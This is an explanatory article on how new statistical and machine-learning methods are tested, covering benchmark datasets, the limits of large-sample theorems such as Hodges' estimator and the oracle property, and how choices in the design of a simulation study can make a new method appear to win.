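# How New Statistical and Machine-Learning Methods Are Tested: Well-Worn Datasets and Stronger Evidence

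## What a new method's paper usually offers as evidence

In statistics and machine learning, a method is a procedure for analysing data, such as a formula that estimates the effect of a drug, a test of whether two groups differ, or an algorithm that learns from examples to recognise faces. It also includes whatever the analyst does to prepare the data and the settings she has to choose. *On "confirmatory" methodological research in statistics and related fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) opens with the complaint that researchers invent methods faster than they compare them. As a result, people with data to analyse often have little evidence about a method beyond the paper in which its inventors introduced it. Such papers usually offer a theorem, an experiment on artificial data, or results on real datasets that many earlier papers have also used.

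### A small example

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients who took a drug for high blood pressure. Each record holds the patient's age, weight, dose and starting pressure, and whether the pressure was under control six months later. These records are a dataset. A statistician invents a method for predicting whether a patient's pressure will be under control from the other four items.

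To test it, she picks 300 records at random and puts them away. The remaining 700 are the training set, on which she may fit and adjust the method as she likes. The 300 are the test set. She predicts the outcome for each of these patients and compares her prediction with the ground truth, the correct answer, which she has because the hospital wrote down what happened. Her performance measure, the number by which she will judge the method, is the error rate:

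$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{300}\sum_{i=1}^{300} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

In this formula, f is the trained method, x_i is what she knows about patient i at the start, y_i is the recorded outcome, and ℓ is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, distinguish this average over the test cases from the quantity people want, which is the expected error over the whole population the patients came from. The average is a fair estimate of the expected error only if the test records played no part in building the method, they are independent draws from that population, and there are enough of them.

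Suppose the method gets 45 of the 300 patients wrong, an error rate of 15%. To judge that rate, the statistician runs an existing method, called the baseline, on the same records. Logistic regression, a standard tool for yes-or-no outcomes, gets 54 wrong, or 18%. The new method looks slightly better, but chance alone typically shifts an error rate of this size by about two percentage points from one set of 300 patients to another.

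If the question is instead how much the drug lowers blood pressure, the records contain no ground truth to check an estimate against, because nobody knows what each patient's pressure would have been without the drug. The statistician can simulate patients instead. She writes down a data-generating process, a rule under which the drug lowers pressure by exactly 8 units and everything else varies at random. She draws 200 artificial patients from it, applies her method, and repeats this 1,000 times. If her estimates average 7.5, the method has a bias of −0.5. Her 95% confidence intervals should contain the true value 95% of the time. If only 880 of the 1,000 contain 8, their coverage is 88% and something is wrong with them.

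Statisticians call this a simulation study. In *Using simulation studies to evaluate statistical methods*, Morris, White and Crowther (2019) describe these studies as computer experiments that create data by pseudo-random sampling. They see the key strength as the researcher knowing the truth, having generated the data.

Finally, suppose the hospital publishes its 1,000 records, and other researchers start scoring their own methods on the same 300 test patients. The records have then become a benchmark dataset, a test shared by a research community. The best-known example is probably MNIST, a set of small grey images of handwritten digits, where the task is to name the digit. Freiesleben and Zezulka list four components of a benchmark: a learning problem, a dataset with a standard split into training and evaluation cases, a metric, and a public leaderboard that ranks the entries. The best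 methods now reach about 99.87% accuracy on MNIST, and researchers regard it as essentially solved. It is also well-worn, meaning that so many papers have analysed it that people in the field know its features and what a good result looks like before they begin.

### The statistician's package

A typical paper on statistical methodology has three parts, according to Friedrich and Friede (2022) in *On the role of benchmarking data sets and simulations*. The first derives the method's mathematical properties, often asymptotic results, which describe how the method behaves as the sample size grows without limit. The second is a simulation study that tests the method on the small samples the theorems leave out, compares it with its competitors, or both. The third applies the method to a real dataset, usually just one. Journals encourage this. The *Biometrical Journal*, for example, asks authors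 to describe a practical problem and apply the new methodology to it.

Morris and colleagues write that simulation can be used to check algebra and computer code, find out whether a large-sample approximation is useful at realistic sample sizes, make sure that a method works in the situations it was designed for, and compare it with other methods. They found at least one simulation study in 199 (75%) of the 264 research articles in the 2015 volume of *Statistics in Medicine*. Simulation studies are less common in psychology's methods research. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* reports finding them in 100 (31%) of 321 articles published in three journals in 2021 and 2022.

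Lange and colleagues reviewed 122 research articles published in 2023 in the *Biometrical Journal* and *Statistics in Medicine*. Of these, 115 contained an empirical study of methods, in which methods are run on simulated or real data to learn about the methods themselves. The study used only simulated data in 100 of the 115 articles (87%), only real data in 11, and both in 4. Articles whose study used only simulated data almost always added an illustration on one or two real datasets.

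In 106 of the 115 articles in the same survey (92%), the methods evaluated included one that the article itself proposed. This is partly to be expected because both journals advertise for new methodology, but earlier surveys of studies on real data found shares not much lower, at 83% and 78%. Lange and colleagues conclude that readers should treat an inventor's first evaluation as provisional and, with few exceptions, as exploratory rather than confirmatory research. Inventors like their own method, know it better than competing methods, and may have already seen the test data while developing it.

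The single real example in a methods paper may add little evidence. A shaky early trial of a COVID-19 treatment prompted Friedrich and Friede to compare several methods for estimating a treatment's effect in a large simulation. They then left the trial itself out of the published paper. Some of the methods could not be applied to it, and the rest gave essentially the same answer, because the trial had flaws that no analysis could repair. Friedrich and Friede were open about this, but readers of an ordinary methods paper cannot know which datasets the authors tried and dropped before finding one that illustrated the method nicely. When the example concerns an estimate or a test, there is also usually no known true answer to check the result against, so the example mainly shows that the method runs on real data and gives a believable number.

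### The machine-learning package

Supervised learning is the branch of machine learning in which a method learns from cases that come with the right answer, like the 700 patients above. Papers in this field instead centre on a table of scores, with a row for each benchmark dataset and a column for each method. Simulation studies are much less common. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, reduces the whole approach to splitting the data, allowing anything on the training set, and ranking the competing methods on the test set.

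Friedrich and Friede give reasons beyond custom for the difference. Many learning algorithms have no explicit probability model behind them, so it is not obvious what data to simulate, and real data of this kind can have thousands of variables whose relationships are hard to imitate. More important, when the task is prediction, the dataset already contains the true labels, so a researcher needs simulation to know the truth only for other tasks. The table below adapts their comparison of what a researcher can measure with each kind of data.

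| Task | Measurable on real datasets | Measurable on simulated data |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating a quantity | Spread of the estimates, length of the confidence intervals | The same, plus bias, mean squared error and coverage |
| Testing a hypothesis | None of the usual measures | Rate of false alarms, power to detect a real effect |
| Predicting or classifying | Accuracy of the predictions | Accuracy of the predictions |

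Statisticians who simulate data can generate as much as they want and know the true answer, but they choose the data-generating process themselves, and any study covers only a tiny part of the endless range of possible processes. Benchmark datasets are closer to the problems people have, but researchers tend to pick the ones that are easiest to get. Friedrich and Friede would like researchers to combine the two approaches, as some already do. One example they cite is a comparison of methods on 40 published meta-analyses (pooled analyses of earlier trials), which added a simulation to measure coverage as well.

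*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues, November 2026) examines the evidence usually offered in machine learning by auditing the literature on SMOTE, a 2002 technique for classification problems where one class is rare. SMOTE adds artificial members of the rare class by placing new points between existing ones that lie near each other, and many later papers change some detail of how it does so. The audit covered the design of 71 empirical studies and found that they all follow the same basic procedure. Each team takes a collection of benchmark datasets, rebalances the classes with its own method, and fits one or more classifiers to the altered data. It then measures how well the classifiers do on held-out cases and compares the results with those of rival methods. The median study includes seven rivals. Most studies now also run a significance test, and the median number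 of datasets has risen to 23 in those published since 2021.

The results suggest that this is no stricter a test than one simulation and one example. Of the 69 studies that propose a method, 68 report that their own is the best overall, which does very little to help a reader choose between the methods. The results don't add up to a ranking either, because a method that leads in one study ranks below the new method in every later study that includes it. Intharah and colleagues chose their papers by hand, favouring influential ones, so the exact proportion may not hold for the whole field.

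Freiesleben and Zezulka take from Hardt the idea that machine learning has an "iron rule", under which an inventor justifies a new algorithm largely by beating the best existing score on a relevant benchmark. Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025) write in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks* that statisticians feel a similar pressure in their simulations, since colleagues often expect a new method to perform best in the study that introduces it. They quote the statistician Bradley Efron's 2001 remark that "it is very difficult to run an honest simulation comparison". Efron thought it easy to cheat without meaning to, by picking favourable examples or by putting less work into tuning the dull old method than the exciting new one.

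### What statisticians rely on in practice

Published evidence of this sort is only part of what persuades people. Gelman and O'Rourke (2013), in *Convincing Evidence*, list eight things that might lead a statistician to believe in a method:

1. Mathematical theory, such as a proof that an estimate converges on the right value.
2. Computer simulations, for instance of how often intervals cover the truth when the model's assumptions are somewhat wrong.
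3. Solutions to toy problems. Their example is a 1981 analysis of a test-preparation programme in eight schools, which compared three ways of estimating its effect: school by school, for all the schools together, and by a compromise between the two.
4. Better performance on benchmark problems, such as predicting house prices in the Boston housing data of 1978, a favourite of textbook writers.
5. Cross-validation and external validation, which both mean checking predictions against cases that the analyst did not use for fitting.
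6. Success in a field of application, where biologists, say, or economists use the method and respect it.
7. Success in the marketplace, on the theory that people who pay for software or a textbook are probably getting something for their money.
8. Face validity, or whether the method seems reasonable at all, which can serve as a minimum requirement.

"None of these is enough on its own," Gelman and O'Rourke write, quoting an earlier essay by Gelman. Theory and simulations are only as good as their assumptions. Results on toy problems and benchmarks may not carry over to the applications people care about. Validation suits only some kinds of prediction, and subject experts and paying customers can both be wrong. Because each source of evidence has its own weaknesses, Gelman and O'Rourke want statisticians to care about all of them. The usual paper on a new method draws on the first four,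 and in machine learning also on the fifth. It cannot offer the sixth or seventh, which take years and depend on other people.

Gelman and O'Rourke also argue that statisticians teach careful design, reliable measurement and unbiased estimation but don't apply these principles when choosing their own methods. Tukey did not run a multiple-comparisons analysis (a correction for testing many differences at once) to find out whether his multiple-comparisons procedure was effective, and Neyman did not adopt hypothesis testing because it had passed a test at the 5% level. They think people rely instead on personal experience, the attitudes of trusted colleagues, and reputation, with a few exceptions, such as psychometricians who fit statistical models to their own exam questions. These claims come from observation within the field, not measurement. In a 2013 blog post about the earlier essay, Gelman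 describes his review of these criteria as "casual and introspective".

Gelman's account of his own career supports the sixth item on the list. He had published maps of how different groups of white Americans voted in 2008, and a political blogger correctly pointed out that some of the numbers made no sense. Gelman and a student spent some months on the model and produced better maps and a better method. He doubts they would have noticed the improvements if they had only been trying to reduce average squared prediction error, because such gains are hard to detect with models of this type, even in large samples. He doesn't claim that every good method needs a live application, and admits that returning to the eight schools, which he calls a dead horse, led to one of his own popular papers.

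Gelman and O'Rourke also worry about what happens after publication. They borrow the medical term "off-label" for the use of a method on a different class of problems from the one where it proved itself, often by people with less time and training than its inventors had. The statistician's blood-pressure method would also be used off-label. A second hospital that picks up her paper may have older patients and less complete records, and its staff already use logistic regression. They need to know whether her method works beyond the cases she showed and whether it works better than what they already use.

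## What a large-sample theorem shows about a method

The theorem in a statistics paper is usually asymptotic. Suppose the statistician in the blood-pressure example wants to estimate θ, the average fall in pressure over six months among all the patients the drug is meant for. Her estimator is a rule that turns the records of n patients into a guess, θ̂ₙ. Papers commonly prove up to three properties of such a rule.

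The most basic is consistency, which means that large errors become ever less likely. For any margin ε, however small,

$$P_\theta\big(|\hat\theta_n-\theta|>\varepsilon\big)\to 0 \quad\text{as } n\to\infty,$$

where P_θ is the probability when the true value is θ. Asymptotic normality describes how the errors scatter:

$$\sqrt{n}\,(\hat\theta_n-\theta)\;\to\; N\big(0,\sigma^2(\theta)\big) \quad\text{in distribution.}$$

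With many patients, the error in the average roughly follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation between patients and n is the number of patients. If the fall in pressure has a standard deviation of 12 units between patients, the average of 400 patients has a standard deviation of 0.6, and a 95% confidence interval is that average plus or minus about 1.2. Most textbook intervals rely on this approximation.

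An estimator is efficient if its limiting variance σ²(θ) equals 1/I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the distribution of one observation changes as θ changes. The statistician R. A. Fisher conjectured that no estimator could have a smaller limiting variance than maximum likelihood, which picks the θ that makes the observed data most probable.

All of these results require assumptions, such as independent patients and a finite variance, and they hold only in the limit as n grows. An estimator that always equals 7 until n reaches a billion, and equals the sample mean from then on, has the same limiting properties as the sample mean. The formulas above therefore can't show whether the hospital's 1,000 records are enough for the limit to be a good approximation.

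### One truth at a time, or all at once

A limit can also hold in a weak or a strong sense. Derumigny, Girard and Guyonvarch (2025), in *Can we have it all?*, set out the difference for confidence intervals. An interval Cₙ is valid pointwise at the 95% level if

$$\text{for every } \theta:\quad \liminf_{n\to\infty} P_\theta(\theta\in C_n)\ge 0.95,$$

and uniformly if

$$\liminf_{n\to\infty}\ \inf_\theta P_\theta(\theta\in C_n)\ge 0.95.$$

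Under the pointwise condition, the sample size at which the interval becomes trustworthy may depend on the true value, which the user does not know. The uniform condition considers the worst true value at each n, so there is some sample size beyond which coverage is at least, say, 94% whatever the true value is. The theorem may not give that sample size.

The standard interval for a proportion is valid only pointwise. Suppose 1 patient in 200 has a serious side effect, so that p = 0.005, and a hospital reports p̂ ± 1.96√(p̂(1−p̂)/n), where p̂ is the share of its n patients affected. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the exact coverage, which rises slowly to 94.5% at 591 patients and then drops to 79.2% at 592. The drop occurs because, at 592 patients, the interval from a sample with exactly one case ends just below 0.005 and so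 misses p. Coverage recovers to 94.8% at 953 patients and falls to 85.2% at 954.

Coverage tends to 95% as n grows for any fixed p between 0 and 1, but for any fixed n it tends to 0 as p approaches 0, because a sample with no cases gives an interval of zero width at 0. Many textbooks therefore advise using the interval only if both np and n(1−p) are at least 5. Brown and colleagues prove that even then, the worst-case coverage is at most 87.5% in the limit.

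According to *Testing Sign Agreement* (2026), the gap between pointwise and uniform guarantees is largely technical in many econometric applications, where reasonable assumptions turn a pointwise guarantee into a uniform one. In less well-behaved problems, however, a test with only a pointwise guarantee can give far too many false alarms even in large samples.

### Joseph Hodges' estimator

Joseph Hodges, a statistician at Berkeley, found the classic example of a misleading limit around 1950. The example overturned Fisher's conjecture and takes only a few lines of algebra.

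For n independent observations from a normal distribution with unknown mean μ and variance 1, the obvious estimate of μ is the sample mean x̄, which has variance 1/n. Its mean squared error, multiplied by n to make errors comparable across sample sizes, is exactly 1 for every μ. Hodges' estimator equals x̄ if the absolute value of x̄ is at least n^(−1/4), and 0 otherwise.

If μ is 0, √n·x̄ is a standard normal variable, and the rule gives a nonzero estimate only when the absolute value of this variable is larger than n^(1/4). At n = 100 the cut-off is 3.16, which the absolute value exceeds in about one sample in 600, and the scaled error is about 0.02. The scaled error shrinks to 0 as n grows.

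If μ is any other fixed number, the threshold n^(−1/4) eventually falls far below |μ|. The rule then almost always keeps x̄, so the scaled error tends to 1. Judged by its limiting error, the new estimator matches the sample mean at every nonzero μ and beats it at 0.

Now let μ sit exactly at the threshold, μ = n^(−1/4). The sample mean falls below μ half the time, and the rule then gives 0 (ignoring the negligible chance that x̄ is below −n^(−1/4)). The error is μ, its square is n^(−1/2), and multiplying by n gives √n. In the other half of samples the rule keeps x̄, with a scaled squared error that averages 1. Together,

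$$n\,E\big[(\hat\mu_n-\mu)^2\big]\;\approx\;\tfrac12\sqrt n+\tfrac12 \;=\;\frac{\sqrt n+1}{2}.$$

| n | Threshold | Scaled error, μ = 0 | Scaled error, μ = 0.1 | Scaled error, μ at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.316 | 0.02 | 1.1 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | about 0 | 50.5 | 50.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.032 | about 0 | 1.0 | 500.5 |

The sample mean would score 1 in every cell. At n = 10,000 and μ = 0.1, Hodges' rule scores 50.5, so it does about as well as the mean of 198 observations. The limit doesn't show this because the error at μ = 0.1 settles back to 1 as n grows further, and at every other fixed μ the limit is also no worse than the sample mean's. But as n grows, the range of μ where the rule does badly moves towards 0, and the error there gets larger.

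### The oracle property

Fifty years later a similar estimator came into wide use in regression. Suppose the statistician has eight measurements on each patient and suspects that several have nothing to do with blood pressure. Least squares, the standard method, gives each of them a coefficient that is almost never exactly 0. Penalised regression chooses the coefficients θ₁, …, θ₈ that minimise

$$\tfrac12\sum_{t=1}^{n}(y_t-x_t'\theta)^2+n\sum_{j=1}^{8}p_\lambda(|\theta_j|).$$

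The sum of squares measures how badly the model fits, and the penalty p_λ adds an amount, controlled by λ, for every coefficient that differs from 0. Some penalties make many coefficients exactly 0, so the analyst selects variables and estimates their effects in one step. The lasso, the best-known version, uses a penalty proportional to each coefficient's size, so it shrinks large coefficients too. In *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties* (2001), Fan and Li proposed a penalty called SCAD that levels off for large coefficients and so barely shrinks them.

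Fan and Li proved that if λ tends to 0 while √n·λ grows without limit, SCAD has what they called the oracle property. With probability tending to 1, it sets every truly zero coefficient to 0, and its estimates of the others have the same limiting distribution as if an oracle had told the analyst which variables to drop. They also tried SCAD on simulated data with 60 observations and true coefficients 3, 1.5, 0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0. Its median error was 44% of least squares' error, against 65% for the lasso and 30% for the oracle.

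Fan and Li saw the connection with Joseph Hodges' estimator as a point in their favour, but Leeb and Pötscher (2007), in *Sparse Estimators and the Oracle Property, or the Return of Hodges' Estimator*, treated it as a warning. They proved that for any estimator that identifies the zero coefficients with probability tending to 1, the worst-case scaled squared error grows without limit as the sample grows, while that of least squares stays bounded.

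1. If the true coefficient is 0, the estimate is 0 with probability tending to 1, by assumption.
2. If the true coefficient is s/√n for some fixed s, a sample of size n is too similar to one from a true coefficient of 0 for the estimator to tell them apart reliably. The estimate is still 0 with probability tending to 1.
3. The error is then s/√n, and the scaled squared error is s². Since s can be any number, no bound holds.

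Leeb and Pötscher then repeated Fan and Li's simulation, but moved the five zero coefficients away from 0 by a range of small amounts. With the original coefficients, SCAD still compared well with least squares. At the worst point, its error was about twice that of least squares with 60 observations and about three times with 960. When they kept Fan and Li's original range of λ as the sample grew, which breaks the conditions of the oracle theorem, the worst-case error stayed at about twice that of least squares.

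An analyst could still reasonably use SCAD despite these figures. It more than halves the error when every coefficient is either very close to zero or clearly large, and Leeb and Pötscher accept that some shrinkage usually helps when there are many variables for the sample size. But SCAD does poorly when coefficients are small and nonzero, which is also when an analyst most needs help deciding whether a variable matters. Whether SCAD is a good choice therefore depends on how many such coefficients she expects, which she can't learn from the oracle property.

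In *On Hodges' Superefficiency and Merits of Oracle Property in Model Selection*, Wu and Zhou (2016) construct estimators with the oracle property by applying a simple thresholding rule to ordinary maximum likelihood estimates. They prove that these estimators perform poorly for some true parameter values. Because the oracle property is so easy to obtain, it is a poor reason to choose one method over another.

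### What theory can settle

Leeb and Pötscher prove that no estimator, however it is tuned, can reliably identify which coefficients are zero and also keep its worst-case error bounded. Similarly, Derumigny and colleagues prove that no confidence interval for a proportion can have coverage that is at least 95% at every sample size and also approaches exactly 95% uniformly. Simulation could never establish either result, because a researcher can't simulate every possible method.

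Theory can also identify the assumption a method depends on. The bootstrap and subsampling both measure uncertainty by recomputing an estimate on samples drawn from the data. *On the uniform asymptotic validity of subsampling and the bootstrap* (2012) shows that they need different conditions, and that subsampling can be uniformly valid in cases where the bootstrap fails even pointwise.

Some theorems give guarantees for finite samples. Derumigny and colleagues widen the usual confidence interval for a mean so that its coverage is at least 95% at every sample size, provided the distribution's kurtosis (a measure of how heavy its tails are) is below a bound. The widening vanishes as the sample grows.

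Conformal prediction gives an even more general guarantee, which *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) explains in detail. Suppose the statistician has 700 training records and wants a 90% interval for a new patient's blood pressure in six months.

1. She fits any predictive model to 350 of the records.
2. She uses it to predict the other 350 and notes the size of each error.
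3. She sorts these errors and takes the 316th smallest, q. The number 316 is 0.9 × 351, rounded up.
4. Her interval for the new patient is the model's prediction plus or minus q.

The proof requires the 350 patients and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one population meet this condition. Under exchangeability, the new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 351 places in the ranking, so it is no larger than q with probability at least 316/351, or just over 90%. A poor model makes q large and the interval wide, but the coverage still holds.

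Exchangeability fails if the new patient comes from a second hospital with older patients. Even when it holds, the 90% coverage is an average over patients and over possible sets of records, so intervals that cover 95% of the younger four-fifths of patients and only 70% of the oldest fifth would meet the guarantee.

### James Hodges and the case for experiments

Such guarantees are rare for the complicated models that statisticians now use. James Hodges (2019), in *Statistical methods research done as science rather than mathematics*, argues that statisticians have relied almost exclusively on mathematics and so understand their own methods poorly. A theorem helps only if someone can prove it and it establishes something useful. Real datasets are finite, he writes, and asymptotic theorems never show how to apply their conclusions to them. When his students looked in the 1990s for published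 checks of the standard large-sample approximations, they found none for logistic regression and one for Cox regression, a standard model for survival times.

James Hodges, a biostatistician at the University of Minnesota, proposes copying the way molecular biologists work. They build a simple model system, form hypotheses about it, test them by experiment, revise them, and finally check the result in a more realistic setting. His example is a model for data in clusters, such as weekly weights of 48 young pigs, in which each pig has its own starting weight and growth rate. Software for fitting this model often estimates the correlation between starting weight and growth rate as exactly −1 or +1, which is absurd for pigs, and he found no literature on when this happens.

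He simplified the model and derived a rough formula to suggest what might cause these estimates. The formula was a poor approximation, but it gave him hypotheses to test on simulated data. With 500 clusters of 21 observations and a true correlation of 0, the fit never went wrong when the error variance was 10 times the variance between clusters. It went wrong in 19% of datasets when the ratio was 100, and in 84% when it was 1,000. These failures include variance estimates of 0, which turned out to have the same cause, too much noise for the size of the study.

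For the realistic check, he used the premiums of 341 health plans in 45 states. He multiplied the errors in the fitted model by larger and larger factors, and the estimated correlation rose from 0.12 to 1 when the factor reached 1.7. He advises adding observations within each cluster, which prevents more bad estimates than adding clusters. He points out that asymptotic theory could not have revealed any of this, because the bad estimates come from a shortage of information that disappears in the limit.

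One real dataset is a weak final check, and his experiments left a result he could not explain. In very noisy data the software returned a correlation of +1 nearly one and a half times as often as −1, even when the true correlation was −0.95. He could only guess that the model or the software was at fault. He accepts that such findings are less certain than a theorem and recommends doing some of both kinds of research. Generalisation is a harder problem, as he also acknowledges. Statisticians have no agreed way of deciding when a result from the cases they simulated will hold in other cases, whereas biologists could conclude that the genetic code was the same in all organisms without examining every one.

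## What a simulation study shows, and how its design can decide the winner

In a paper that introduces a new method, the inventor usually also chooses the cases to simulate. Her choices are easier to see if we follow a study in the order that Morris and colleagues recommend: aims, data-generating process, estimand, methods and performance measures.

### Planning a simulation

The statistician with the blood-pressure data first has to decide what her simulation is for. If she only wants to show that her method can work, she needs only a few settings of the kind she designed it for. To find out where it fails, she should try settings that are hard for it, including unrealistic ones. To advise a hospital on which of several methods to use, she needs realistic settings and a fair set of competing methods. Bartoš and colleagues write that authors often describe their simulations as extensive when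 many of them mainly show that a method can work. They add that other methodologists know this, but people who rely on simulations to choose a method may not.

Next she needs a data-generating process. Morris and colleagues read a random sample of 100 of the *Statistics in Medicine* articles with simulation studies. In 97, researchers drew random numbers from a formula. In the other three, they drew repeatedly from a real dataset. This keeps the quirks of real data but covers only one population, whose features exactly match the dataset's. If a small trial happened to find a difference of 2 units between drug and placebo, the true effect in data resampled from it is 2 units, even if the drug does nothing.

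Researchers have much more freedom when they generate data from a formula. Of the 97 studies that did so, 27 took numbers such as effect sizes from real data, one took only some of them from real data, and the other 69 used no real data. The most careful study in the sample drew its settings from 14,886 published meta-analyses. Individual studies used anywhere from a single data-generating process to 42 billion.

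The estimand is the quantity that a method should estimate, and it is easy to get wrong. Suppose half of the hospital's patients are younger, and that without the drug, 80% of them and 20% of the older half have their blood pressure under control. If the drug multiplies every patient's odds of control by 4, control rises to 94% among the younger patients, to 50% among the older ones, and from 50% to 72% overall. The odds ratio is 4 within each group but only 2.6 overall. Both ratios are correct, but they are different estimands. If the statistician writes 4 into her data-generating process and scores every method against it, a method that correctly estimates the overall ratio will look badly biased.

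She also has to decide which methods to compare, and Morris and colleagues advise reviewing the literature so that no relevant one is missing. *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* points out that "method" can mean a statistical procedure, a particular setting of that procedure, or a piece of software that carries it out. A study of a single method is hard to interpret unless there is a clear standard to meet, such as false alarms in 5% of tests.

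The performance measures come last and need to be read together. Short confidence intervals are good only if they contain the true value as often as they should, and a researcher may reasonably accept a little bias in exchange for estimates that vary much less.

### How many repetitions are enough

If the statistician ran her whole simulation again with new random numbers, she would get slightly different results. Statisticians call this variation Monte Carlo error. For a percentage such as coverage, its standard error is

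$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{R}},$$

where p is the true percentage, written as a proportion, and R is the number of repetitions. At a coverage of 95%, 1,000 repetitions give a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. A perfectly good interval could therefore easily show a coverage of 94% or 96%. To bring the standard error down to 0.5 points, she needs 1,900 repetitions. Percentages near the middle take more: for a test that detects a real effect half of the time, the same precision needs 10,000.

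Her earlier results hold up under this check. Coverage of 88% in 1,000 repetitions has a standard error of about 1 point, so a shortfall of 7 points is too large to be due to chance. The standard error of the bias is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by √R. If her estimates have a standard deviation of 1.7 units, the standard error is 0.05, and the bias of −0.5 is about nine times as large. But 1,000 repetitions of each method would not be enough for her to prefer one with 95.1% coverage to one with 94.4%.

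Few authors publish this calculation. In *A systematic review of simulation studies which compare existing statistical methods*, Abell, Maher and colleagues (2023) reviewed simulations of methods for handling trial patients who do not take their assigned treatment. Only three of the papers justified their number of repetitions.

More repetitions can make Monte Carlo error as small as the researcher likes, but they reduce no other error. A million repetitions would estimate the coverage very precisely for one data-generating process, but would not show what it is for a different one.

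### When the method and the data share assumptions

Comparing the mean with the median shows how the choice of data-generating process can decide the result of a simulation. Both estimate the centre of a symmetric distribution. In large samples from a normal distribution, the variance of the median is about 57% larger than that of the mean. In large samples from a double exponential distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the variance of the median is only half that of the mean. Someone proposing the median could therefore simulate only double exponential data, someone defending the mean could simulate only normal data, and each would correctly find that their own estimator had the smaller variance.

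The same thing happens with more complicated methods. Chipman and Bingham (2021), in *Let’s practice what we preach*, compared the lasso with a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They generated outcomes from a linear formula that included some variables and some products of two variables. The lasso could choose from all the variables and all such products, so it could in principle recover the true formula. The random forest had to approximate it by splitting patients into groups. Chipman and Bingham expected the lasso to win, and it clearly did, although its accuracy varied more across settings than the random forest's.

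They were illustrating how to design a simulation, and they explained why the lasso had the advantage. If the lasso had been their own new method, a reader could have mistaken the same results for evidence that it predicts better in general. If the outcome had instead depended on sharp thresholds, such as a drug that works only above a certain dose, the random forest would probably have had the advantage.

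In practice, nobody knows the true formula behind real data. Basing the simulation on the dataset that prompted the research helps a little, but Morris and colleagues warn that one such dataset may not convince readers that a method is suitable for general use.

### A method invented to be no better

In *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Kook and Reeve (2022) invented a method that they expected to have no advantage, tested it fairly, and then changed the simulation until the method looked like an improvement.

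The method, AINET, predicts a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient will have a heart attack. It modifies the elastic net, a form of logistic regression that combines the lasso's penalty with one on squared coefficients. The penalty is

$$\lambda\Big(\alpha\sum_j w_j|\beta_j| + \tfrac12(1-\alpha)\sum_j w_j\beta_j^2\Big),$$

where β_j is the coefficient of variable j, λ sets the strength of the penalty and α the balance between its two parts. In the ordinary elastic net every weight w_j is 1. AINET first fits a random forest, measures how much each variable contributes to its predictions, and sets w_j to 1 minus that variable's share of the total. Important variables therefore get a lighter penalty. This sounds sensible, but it changes very little. With 20 equally important variables, every weight is 0.95, and a variable three times as important as the average still gets 0.85.

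Pawel and colleagues wrote a protocol and registered it publicly before they ran the main study. It set out 128 conditions that differed in the number of patients, how common the outcome was, how strongly the variables were correlated, and the number of events per variable. Events per variable is the number of patients who had the outcome divided by the number of variables, and a low value makes a model hard to fit. The competitors were logistic regression, the elastic net, a random forest, and the adaptive elastic net, which takes its weights from a first regression.

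The main performance measure was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), so lower is better. A trial run suggested that the squared differences had a variance of at most 0.2. Each repetition scored the methods on 10,000 new patients. Pawel and colleagues wanted a standard error of 0.0001, so they needed 0.2 / (10,000 × 0.0001²) = 2,000 repetitions per condition.

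The registered study found no advantage for AINET, which performed virtually the same as the elastic net in every condition. Logistic regression beat AINET in most conditions, as one would expect, because Pawel and colleagues had generated the data from a logistic regression model. AINET beat logistic regression only in samples of 100 patients with at most one event per variable and an outcome that was not too rare. It also beat the adaptive elastic net in almost every condition.

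They then made three changes, each of which an author could have defended:

1. They altered the data-generating process so that only a few variables mattered and added a non-linear effect. AINET now beat logistic regression when there were few events per variable.
2. AINET was still hardly better than the elastic net, if at all, so they dropped the elastic net from the comparison. An author could argue that the remaining competitors already included a less flexible method, a more flexible one and one about as flexible as AINET.
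3. In some conditions AINET still did not win, so they reported only those with few events per variable. Journals want short papers, and an author could say that AINET was meant for data with many variables and few patients.

With these changes, a reader would have seen AINET beat three well-known competitors. The differences were small in absolute terms. For the conditions in which 5% of patients had the outcome, Pawel and colleagues plotted differences in Brier score on a scale from 0.03 in AINET's favour to 0.01 against it. For comparison, a forecaster who gives every patient a 5% chance has a Brier score of 0.0475. But the standard error was near 0.0001, so a reader could not dismiss even a difference in the third decimal place as noise.

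The scaled Brier score compares a method's Brier score with that of predicting the average rate for everyone. In the honest study's smallest samples with a rare outcome and few events per variable, AINET did better than logistic regression and the random forest on this score but worse on the ordinary one. Pawel and colleagues advise caution about these conditions, but an author who had not fixed the measure in advance could have switched to the scaled score and claimed that AINET was better.

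Their paper lists other ways to get a favourable result. Researchers whose study has few repetitions can add more until their preferred method is ahead, or try new starting seeds for the random numbers. They can also decide afterwards what to do when a method fails to produce an answer. Suppose two methods each have an average error of 10 on 800 easy datasets and 30 on 200 hard ones, so both average 14 overall. If one of them crashes on all the hard datasets and the researchers leave those runs out, its average error drops to 10 and it looks better. Bartoš and colleagues suggest reporting how often each method fails and giving results under several ways of handling failures, such as replacing the failed method with a simpler one, as an analyst would in practice.

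The AINET experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does. Pawel and colleagues did all this on purpose, and they think such deliberate behaviour is far from the norm. They worry more about honest researchers who make one convenient choice at a time and find a good reason for each.

### Writing the plan down first

They mainly recommend writing a protocol, preferably filed with a time stamp before the main simulation starts. It should state the data-generating processes, competitors, settings, performance measures and number of repetitions, and what will happen when a method fails. In the protocol for AINET, for instance, the team planned to leave out failed runs, report how many there were, and consider changing a condition if more than 10% of its runs failed.

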